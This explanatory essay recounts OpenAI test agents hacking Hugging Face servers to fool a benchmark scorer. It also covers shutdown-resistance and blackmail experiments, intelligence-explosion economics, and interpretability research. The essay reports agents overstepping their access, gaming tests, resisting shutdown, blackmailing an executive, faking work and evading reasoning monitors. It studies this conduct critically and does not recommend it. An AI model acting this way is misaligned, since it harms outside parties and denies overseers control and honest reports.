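In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had asked them to. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, which tests AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records with a colleague from Redwood Research, which works on keeping such systems under control.

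OpenAI was running the agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, on computers it had tried to seal off from the internet. Each task identifies a weakness in a piece of software, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden string of characters called the flag. The agents' instructions ruled out any other method.

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible because the named weakness can't be used to get the flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one ((0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700)).

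### From a request for help to a break-in

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could find it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 had joined this message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, passed on notes when their runs were about to end, and eventually signed some messages cryptographically because one agent had accidentally impersonated another.

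On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. The next day agents got into the company's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 then active on the board.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and an alert that day prompted the investigation that ended the episode. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

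METR estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with some of its normal safeguards switched off.

### What the agents were after

METR had about 1,300 transcripts of the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked. Its descriptions of an agent's beliefs or motives are inferences from this text.

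Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without solving it. They held back from relying on this method because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer, and less to steal answers.

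OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so any of these agents could have submitted its calculated flag and received full marks. OpenAI said they did all this for "no improvement on evaluation score".

METR also examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or the records of earlier attempts. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 and solutions for about 30, while OpenAI's account puts more weight on the search for solutions. The two motives are hard to separate because the record of an earlier attempt might contain both a solution and information about the scorer. The counts are rough because METR had the agents sorted by GPT-5.6 Sol, a model whose own agents had taken part in the attack, and had no time to check the results closely.

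METR found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and then carried on. One gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it". A few refused to take part, but METR found none that tried to alert a human. Before METR's study came out, Fortune (2026) had suggested that the models might not have regarded what they were doing as cheating. That suggestion has held up less well than a remark Fortune quoted from a Hugging Face employee, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

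An agent that knew how the scorer worked would still have cheated, but it would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face. Extra reasoning did not correct the agents' false belief about the scorer, and mostly gave them more time to act on it. OpenAI found that the agents responsible for most of the activity used an exceptional amount of reasoning, and that some tried riskier methods the longer they worked on an impossible task.

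### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI could have prevented this without a theory of intelligence. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent use an improvised message board and saw agents reach the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded a shared system. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests three days later, although the managers in charge of the response still did not understand the significance of the message board.

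OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning, but was not using it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version, which it improved with the benefit of hindsight, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI also reports that in later tests, giving the model the standard ChatGPT instructions and software cut its tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

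OpenAI also reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised messages between agents had become more common as training went on. Training had rewarded some of the cheating. This fits Hendrycks's argument about selection, because the behaviour that spread was behaviour that raised the score. Counting such attempts would have shown the trend, even if nobody could explain what was happening inside the model.

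### Pauses, a lawsuit and investigations

By 23 July OpenAI had shut down nearly all work with the research model and closely related models and locked away their files. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, one stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

On 20 September another research model gained limited access to the internet during training. Five days later OpenAI announced that it was pausing the training of its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes other incidents the company disclosed that day. Agents gathering data from the Department of Education had found access keys meant for developers, and others had copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission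 and posted it elsewhere. The incidents did not appear to expose any non-public information.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the company's figure for the length of the pause, but California's lawyers say it lasted only five days. The two sides are probably counting from different dates, since training resumed 11 days after the incident on 20 September but only six days after the announcement on 25 September.

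OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents attack its own defences, and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in the company's internal systems in a separate review. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

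By early October, Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) was describing a much wider review of what OpenAI's agents had done. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it lost control of its agents at least 80 times in internal tests and had disclosed only 27 of these cases. The title of Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) presents this as an admission, but the article attributes the number to the complaint.

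OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI replied that every large developer faces such risks and that the lawsuit singles out one company. OpenAI has also agreed to let four outside organisations examine its models and training data, though one of them, Apollo Research, may study only models and training periods agreed in advance. Inc. Russia also mentions reports that a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has been delayed, but OpenAI has not confirmed that any delay is linked to the incidents.

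Two days after California sued, Arizona's attorney general announced a criminal investigation. According to Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành* (2026), the investigation concerns signs that agents from OpenAI and other companies entered banks' networks. The attorney general has not named the banks and has not yet decided whether to bring charges.

### In what sense the attack was self-defeating

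The attack was a waste of effort in terms of the test score, and it led OpenAI to stop using the research model. Training had rewarded persistence and cheating, and these traits led people to shut down the line of models that had them. This resembles evolutionary suicide, except that people made the decision and could change how they trained the next model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, stayed in use, and METR used it to analyse the attack.

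The agents may not have risked anything they valued. An agent's run ends when it submits an answer or uses up its budget, whatever later happens to the model. Locking the model away on 23 July did not affect an agent whose run had ended on 12 July. If that agent was pursuing only a score, losing the model did not make its plan any worse.

METR's transcripts contain some direct evidence that the agents did not put their own continuation first. Agents volunteered for several experiments on the message board that could crash their own runs. One agent with a large budget left considered ending its run early to send back information about the scorer. It had already seen its flag by a forbidden route and thought this had spoiled its score. It wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget but apparently agreed.

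METR also saw no sign of agents living off the others' work, as the cheating strains of *Myxococcus* do. These agents were mostly copies of one model, which OpenAI had trained to collaborate, so their generosity may not carry over to agents from rival companies. But agents that valued their own survival above everything would not have behaved this way.

### Experiments on shutdown resistance

*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, tested whether models resist being switched off. Models were given a series of easy maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. In an early set of 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown 7 times, although it had been told to allow it. In later tests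 of 13 models, one interfered in up to 97 per cent of runs despite an explicit instruction not to, while other models hardly ever resisted.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed a simpler explanation, that the models had been given conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, without being told which took priority. When the researchers added that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting.

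Palisade then tried clearer wording too, which reduced the resistance, but o3 and xAI's Grok 4 still interfered in some runs. Models were also more likely to resist when also told that they would never run again. Conflicting orders do not easily explain that result, though the models might have been imitating the many stories in which a machine fights for its life.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested how 16 models responded to the threat of being replaced. Each model managed email at an invented company, where the messages revealed that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. Some models blackmailed the executive even when the emails stated that the replacement would pursue the same goal, so concern for that goal cannot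 fully explain the blackmail.

However, the researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to prevent the replacement, and the result depended heavily on whether a model believed the story. In a version that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded it was being tested.

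Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argued in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that many studies of AI scheming lack proper control conditions and use words such as "wants" without enough evidence. They compared this research with the attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers read too much into striking anecdotes. The criticism applies less to Palisade's later work, which covered more than 100,000 runs and varied the instructions systematically.

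Task completion and unclear orders probably explain most of the resistance in the maths experiments. The rest is unexplained, though a preference for survival is one possibility. Unclear orders do not explain the Hugging Face attack, however, because those agents had an explicit rule about which method to use and often wrote that they were breaking it. A clear order may therefore work for a model with a few easy sums to finish but fail with a very persistent agent on an impossible task. Such an agent could also resist being switched off simply to finish its task, as the theory of instrumental goals predicts.

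### How serious the danger was

The attack is good evidence that AI agents will seek access and resources as a means to another goal, in this case a test score. Of the 100 agents METR examined, 66 showed a general interest in gaining credentials or infrastructure, beyond any particular answer they needed. Omohundro predicted in 2008 that capable systems would acquire resources in this way.

The known damage was modest. According to California's complaint, Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks on repairs. None of these incidents came close to threatening human survival. The agents were looking for clues about a scorer, and they depended on computers that the owners could switch off once they knew what was happening.

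Luck helped limit the damage. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at almost the same moment. METR could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the rest a day later, but OpenAI did not stop the tests until a week after that. METR's inquiry did not cover whether the agents would have done more harm in other circumstances. The small amount of damage is therefore weak evidence of what agents this capable would do if a more destructive action seemed useful for their task.

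## AI used to build better AI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had time to lock a model away, find out what had gone wrong and change how it trained the next one. It might have had much less time if AI systems had been doing most of the building of their successors. I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could outdo its human designers. He added that such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

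### A loop and its rate

Good's argument gives a reason to expect a loop, but it doesn't show that the loop would speed up. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent better, the second designs one that is 5 per cent better again, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine is better than the one before, but the total gain over the first never exceeds about 21 per cent.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object to Good's argument because improvements may become harder to find faster than machines get better at finding them, or research may have to wait for something other than intelligence. Feedback alone is also not unusual, since engineers have long used computers to design computers. They therefore ask under what conditions AI would reach "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress keeps speeding up with no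 growth in human staff, computing power or other outside inputs. The answer depends on whether a single number is above 1, as with the neutron multiplication factor in a reactor.

Some researchers avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. Two of them explain in a METR note (2026) that some people use it for any feedback, and others only for growth that is fully autonomous or faster than exponential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that the feedback loop could run through many AI agents, people and computers without any program rewriting its own code. It also notes that AI doing a growing share of the work does not prove a sustained loop exists.

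Faster progress doesn't prove it either. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up even while each improvement takes more work than the last, as long as the amount of work done each month grows faster still. AI companies have been rapidly hiring people and buying chips, so some acceleration would be unsurprising even if AI contributed nothing.

### The growth model

Cunningham and colleagues build on a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, so that when *A* doubles, developers need half as much computing power to reach the same ability. Let *E* be the research effort going on at a given time. The speed at which *A* rises is proportional to

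*A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps when researchers work at the same time. Doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5, because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for the same result. The exponent β measures how quickly the easy ideas run out. With constant effort, the growth rate of *A* falls by a factor of 2^β each time *A* doubles.

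The growth rate is the speed divided by *A*, so it is proportional to *E*^λ × *A*^−β. While people do the research, *E* depends on hiring. If AI does all of it, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers when the software is twice as efficient. *E* then grows in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate varies as *A*^(λ−β).

Suppose λ − β is 0.2 and the first doubling takes a year. Each doubling then takes 87 per cent (2^−0.2) as long as the one before. Ten doublings, which multiply efficiency about a thousandfold, take 5.8 years. Infinitely many would take only 7.7 years, because the sum 1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + … is finite.

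If λ − β is −0.2, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last. Ten doublings take about 20 years, and progress continues for ever but keeps slowing down. A fairly small change in how fast ideas run out can therefore make the difference between an explosion and a steady slowdown. Nothing real becomes infinitely efficient, so in the explosive case something outside the model must eventually stop the growth.

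### What the model leaves out

Any part of the work that AI can't speed up could limit progress. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process eventually needed no computing power, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how Anthropic's Claude models produced so much code that human review became the constraint at the company.

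Computing power may be a tighter limit. People who research AI learn mostly by experiment. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of its products. A million AI systems doing research with the same chips would have many ideas but would wait a long time to test them.

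In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that researchers can often predict a large system's results from small ones. This reply is weaker if the important improvements work only at large scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that efficiency in the main stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some of the past gain may therefore have depended on having more chips each year.

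Training runs also take months. Eth and Davidson think this would delay an explosion but not prevent it. If efficiency improved thirtyfold, a developer could finish training in a third of the time and still put ten times as much effective computing power into the new model. It is less clear whether the necessary data would exist. A computer can check a faster algorithm automatically, but it can't as easily check whether a system has good judgement about running a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues therefore allow for a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving AI and at similar checkable work, while its usefulness elsewhere rises much more slowly.

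The model also leaves out some helpful feedback. More capable AI earns money that buys more chips, and it may help to design and manufacture better ones. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) treats software, chip technology and chip production as separate feedback loops. The two hardware loops would probably run more slowly than the software loop because they depend on factories, but they would allow more experiments.

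### Estimating the returns to research

Eth and Davidson reduce the question to one number, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. In the growth model, *r* equals λ/β, so an explosion occurs only if *r* is above 1.

One illustration uses a single AI researcher who writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles, so the same computer can run two researchers. If the next two doublings need 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If they need 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if the pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into 8 months. The tipping point between slowing down and speeding up is where each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last.

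Nobody has to wait for automated research to estimate *r*, since human research should show the same diminishing returns. The research group Epoch AI compared how fast several kinds of software improved with how fast the number of researchers grew. The last column below gives what its central estimates would imply if AI did all the research, with λ equal to 1:

| Field | Estimate of *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
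|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 119% |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 94% |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 | 77% |
| Solving logic problems | 3.5 | 61% |

Most of these estimates are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. For computer vision, which Eth and Davidson consider the most relevant of the five, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. That range includes both the explosion and the fizzle worked out earlier, which correspond to *r* = 1.25 and *r* = 0.83 when λ = 1.

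Eth and Davidson then adjust for what such figures miss. They allow up to a factor of two for techniques that improve a model after its main training, and perhaps another factor of two for entirely new abilities, which gives a best guess of 1 to 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because past researchers had more computing power every year. These adjustments are judgements, and any one of them could move the estimate from one side of 1 to the other.

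Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also found estimates both above and below 1 for three areas of AI, and they think the available measures of research effort and of its results are both very poor. A commenter on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a later 2025 paper, complained that half the inputs to one estimate were guesses by five laboratory employees. The complaint is fair, because a formula can show which quantities matter but can't make guesses about them more reliable.

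A fizzle could still be fast. If *r* were 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation took a month, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Systems already good enough to replace every AI researcher would improve roughly thirtyfold in ten months.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much AI would have to add to research effort for the present loop to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They estimate that software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, which makes *r* about 1. Multiplying efficiency by 2.72 raises the index by about 6.5 points. Each extra point would therefore have to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

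Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic staff estimated in 2026 that AI had made them about four times as productive. If the whole gain came with those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent (4^(1/16) = 1.09), which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high, though they think recent points have raised productivity more than earlier ones.

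The comparison is sensitive to the estimates used. One estimate they list is that software efficiency has been improving tenfold a year. Using that figure instead of threefold, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to 7 per cent, so the same 9 per cent would be enough. Research inputs may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. METR's note describes the calibration as "very loose" and says that the economists can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

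In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, it would have to be only 1.7 times stronger. Much of a gap this large could come from how far one trusts what Anthropic's staff say about their own productivity gains. If AI had actually made them 1.5 times as productive, each point would have added 2.6 per cent, and the loop would have to be about six times stronger to sustain itself.

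### What the companies report

Most of the evidence about AI research inside AI companies comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021 to 2024. It also compares Claude's choices of the next step in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview's choices were better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for 2025 models.

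In September Anthropic announced that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. The same month it reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress.

Those two findings are compatible. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). AI helps with the other 74 per cent too, but experiments still have to wait for chips.

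Outside researchers disagree about how to interpret Anthropic's numbers. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) inferred from the eightfold increase in code that coding agents had more than doubled a typical Anthropic researcher's output. His estimate assumes each line is worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues reject his conclusion. In May, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and partly because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

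A chart from OpenAI, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the jump in late July came when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. However, researchers could spend a great deal on agents that save them little time. Naam reads OpenAI's data as showing that AI can still automate only short stretches of the research process, and he sees no sign of faster progress overall.

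Newer evidence challenges the second half of that claim. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, from November 2026, discusses a METR report on Anthropic's internal records. METR found that AI progress sped up in late 2025 and that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check the result, because the measure of capability is Anthropic's own and much of the data is secret. The estimate could also be right without the speed of progress having doubled. If progress had become 1.5 times as fast, for instance, AI would account for a 40 per cent increase in speed.

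The same essay cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who agree that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it costs more than the last. One would expect this if β were high and companies were offsetting it by spending more.

A public test provides evidence that doesn't depend on company records. Volunteers have competed to train a small language model as fast as possible, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 successive improvements made training 33 times faster. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version of the program and up to $10,000 each to improve it further, but they made only small contributions. The test was hard because the easiest improvements had already been made, but the leading companies are also working on software that people have been optimising for years.

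### Does more intelligence buy much?

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that intelligence is always tied to particular surroundings. In his view, a human mind depends on a human body, an upbringing, tools and a culture, and most of what people can do comes from civilisation rather than individual brains. Improving one brain would soon achieve little, because everything around it would stay the same. He also noted that the people and money devoted to science had grown exponentially while science progressed at a roughly steady rate.

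In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how much a mind gains by using its thinking to think better. He took human evolution as a sign that returns to better cognition do not fall steeply. Human brains are about four times as large as those of chimpanzees, evolution did not need more and more time for each increase in size, and the practical difference between the two species is enormous. Yudkowsky also pointed out that engineers kept doubling the power of computer chips although their own brains never got faster. He argued that if the engineers had been running on those chips, the doublings would have come sooner and sooner.

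The evolutionary evidence is mixed. People 100,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours but only simple technology. As Chollet argues, they lacked the accumulated knowledge of other people.

Chollet's essay has held up worst in mathematics. Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* reports that in 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. The model needed neither a body nor much experience of the world to do this. But Noahpinion's article also reports that the economy has changed remarkably little, with decent productivity growth and no great disruption of employment, much as Chollet would have predicted. The code review backlog at Anthropic also fits his argument.

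Yudkowsky's argument has been neither refuted nor proven. The estimates of *r* do not show the steep diminishing returns that would refute it, and economists are now trying to measure the quantity he wanted measured. But progress so far has come with staff and chips roughly tripling every year, so it is weak evidence of what a system could do by improving itself on fixed hardware.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research is more like mathematics than like running an economy, because there are many modest ideas to find and a persistent machine can try them all. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples and takes the low-hanging ones. If the robot can't reach the higher branches, the harvest speeds up at first and then returns to the pace of the people on ladders. Both descriptions fit what has happened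 so far, but if AI agents kept finding improvements after researchers stopped adding chips, that would favor Patel's view.

### Why speed matters and what it can't explain

The first of the warnings OpenAI overlooked came about six weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, so at that pace it would improve by around a fifth in six weeks. In their example of an intelligence explosion with *r* = 3, the first doubling takes a month and the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Those four doublings would make the software sixteen times as efficient in about six weeks.

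A safety team that needs 30 days to examine each new model can examine every model if one arrives every 180 days, but only two in five if one arrives every 12 days. AI could do the checking faster, but people would then be relying on systems much like the ones being examined, and any error the checks missed could compound as each system modified the next.

When AI is used to build better AI, the speed of improvement does not give an AI a harmful goal, and slow improvement could also produce a hostile system over decades. Speed makes an existing mistake harder to catch, so it supports the conditional claim about self-destructive intelligence but not the structural one.

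Acceleration could also change the race between developers. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a small difference in skill between two companies or countries could become a very large difference in power. In the racing model, a developer with a bigger lead can be more careful. But if everyone expects the leader's advantage to become permanent, each team has more reason to skip precautions before that happens.

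Some of the people with the most access to the evidence take seriously the possibility of a fast loop in which AI improves AI. In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, published a joint paper on the subject. The Brazilian magazine Exame presented it as a warning that the pace of AI development could become uncontrollable within a few years. According to tentative extrapolations mentioned in the paper, AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

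Clark had already estimated a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. In August 2025, METR surveyed forecasters on a related question, whether the growth rate of effective computing power would triple by 2029. The median expert put the chance at 20 per cent and the median superforecaster at 8 per cent. Clark's estimate and the forecasters' can both be reasonable, because an AI could build its successor without doing so any faster than people do. Clark and Pachocki see data that outsiders don't, but they also work for companies that gain when investors believe AI is about to become far more powerful.

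Better data could narrow these forecasts a good deal. But even someone who knew λ and β exactly would have only trend knowledge, and could predict how fast the next systems would improve but not what they would try to do.

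## How far trained AI models can be understood

An engineer can predict what an ordinary program will do by reading the instructions somebody wrote for it. But a language model's developers write only a fairly short program that trains the model, and the training produces the instructions the model follows.

A trained model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input into an output by a fixed series of simple calculations. Suppose a model has one parameter, *w*, and multiplies its input by *w*. The input is 2 and the right answer is 6. If *w* starts at 1, the model answers 2, and its squared error, (2*w* − 6)², is 16. The slope of the error is −16, so raising *w* will reduce the error. Training moves *w* against the slope by a small fraction of the slope's size. If that fraction is 0.05, *w* rises by 0.8 to 1.8, and the answer rises to 3.6. The next step raises *w* to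 2.28, and after enough steps it settles at 3.

Anyone who looks at this model can see that it multiplies by three. A large language model has many billions of parameters, and training adjusts them in much the same way, first to predict the next piece of text and later to earn higher ratings for its answers. Its developers can print out every parameter without learning why the model gave a particular answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares training to evolution, which has simple basic principles but produces extremely intricate organisms.

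### Tracing one answer

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the procedure a trained model follows from the numbers that make it up. Individual neurons, the model's basic calculating units, are a poor place to start because most respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons.

Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. Using a method described in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, they trained a "replacement model" to imitate part of the original. The replacement has 30 million units called features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it, so one that responds to passages about Texas is labeled "Texas". They then calculate how strongly the active features affect one another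 and draw a diagram of the strongest links.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" examines how a model correctly completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised the answer, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. The paper's diagram of the model's computation shows both a two-step path through "Texas" features and a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin".

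A diagram of the replacement model could be wrong about the original, so the researchers intervened in the original. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" features, it gave answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, it answered "Sacramento". These results are good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step.

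The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A trained person usually needs an hour or two to understand one of the diagrams it produces. They also examined a model deliberately trained to exploit faults in the system that graded it, and found features for those faults active in every conversation, but they already knew what they were looking for.

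They think there is a significant chance that their method would miss a dangerous mechanism, so finding nothing is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of containing such a mechanism, and an inspection would find it 25 per cent of the time. If the inspection finds nothing, the chance that the model contains one is still 7.7 per cent (0.075/0.975). If inspections found 95 per cent of such mechanisms, that chance would fall to about 0.6 per cent.

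### Words the model does not write

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the concepts a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it writes them. They measured how a small change to the model's internal state, partway through its calculation, would affect the words it produces then or later. To do this, they averaged ∂*h*_final/∂*h* over 1,000 texts, where *h* is the state at one layer and *h*_final is the state from which the model picks its next word. Applying this average to any state gives a ranked list of words.

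For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in the list, though it is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps on 50 two-step questions produced the intended new answer 54 per cent of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with two larger models.

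The patterns account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's internal activity, and some tasks do not depend on them at all. In one test, the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model processed a Spanish passage. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

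This research is directly useful in safety testing. During some tests, the lists contained words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed those patterns, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it had not before. This strengthens the worry that a model's good behaviour in a test may depend on it detecting that it is being tested.

The findings also suggested a new way to train models. If a model reasons with patterns for things it might say, then training it in what to say when someone interrupts and asks it to reflect should change its behaviour even when nobody interrupts. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 this way, then asked it for a progress report in 27 cases where an agent had failed to find a software bug and had faked one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average dishonesty fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Suppressing the patterns for words about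 ethics and reflection raised it to 0.22, which suggests that the training worked for the reason they expected.

Their tool detects only concepts with a single-word name, or nearly so, and a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are related. Some lists make no sense to anyone. A harmful habit that training had made automatic might not appear in the lists, just as the model could write Spanish without relying on the pattern for "Spanish". The researchers therefore do not claim that monitoring these patterns would be enough to catch a dangerous plan. Most of the results come from Anthropic's study of its own models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

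### Reading what the model writes

A much easier way to follow a model's reasoning is to read the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer. METR's account of why agents attacked Hugging Face relies largely on such text. The text may not be complete or accurate, but when a model needs to write down its steps to solve a hard problem, those steps are difficult to hide.

This source of evidence may be getting worse. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information. These findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade its monitors. Astra behaved better than its predecessor in the company's other tests, but a model can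 behave better on average and also be harder to catch when it misbehaves.

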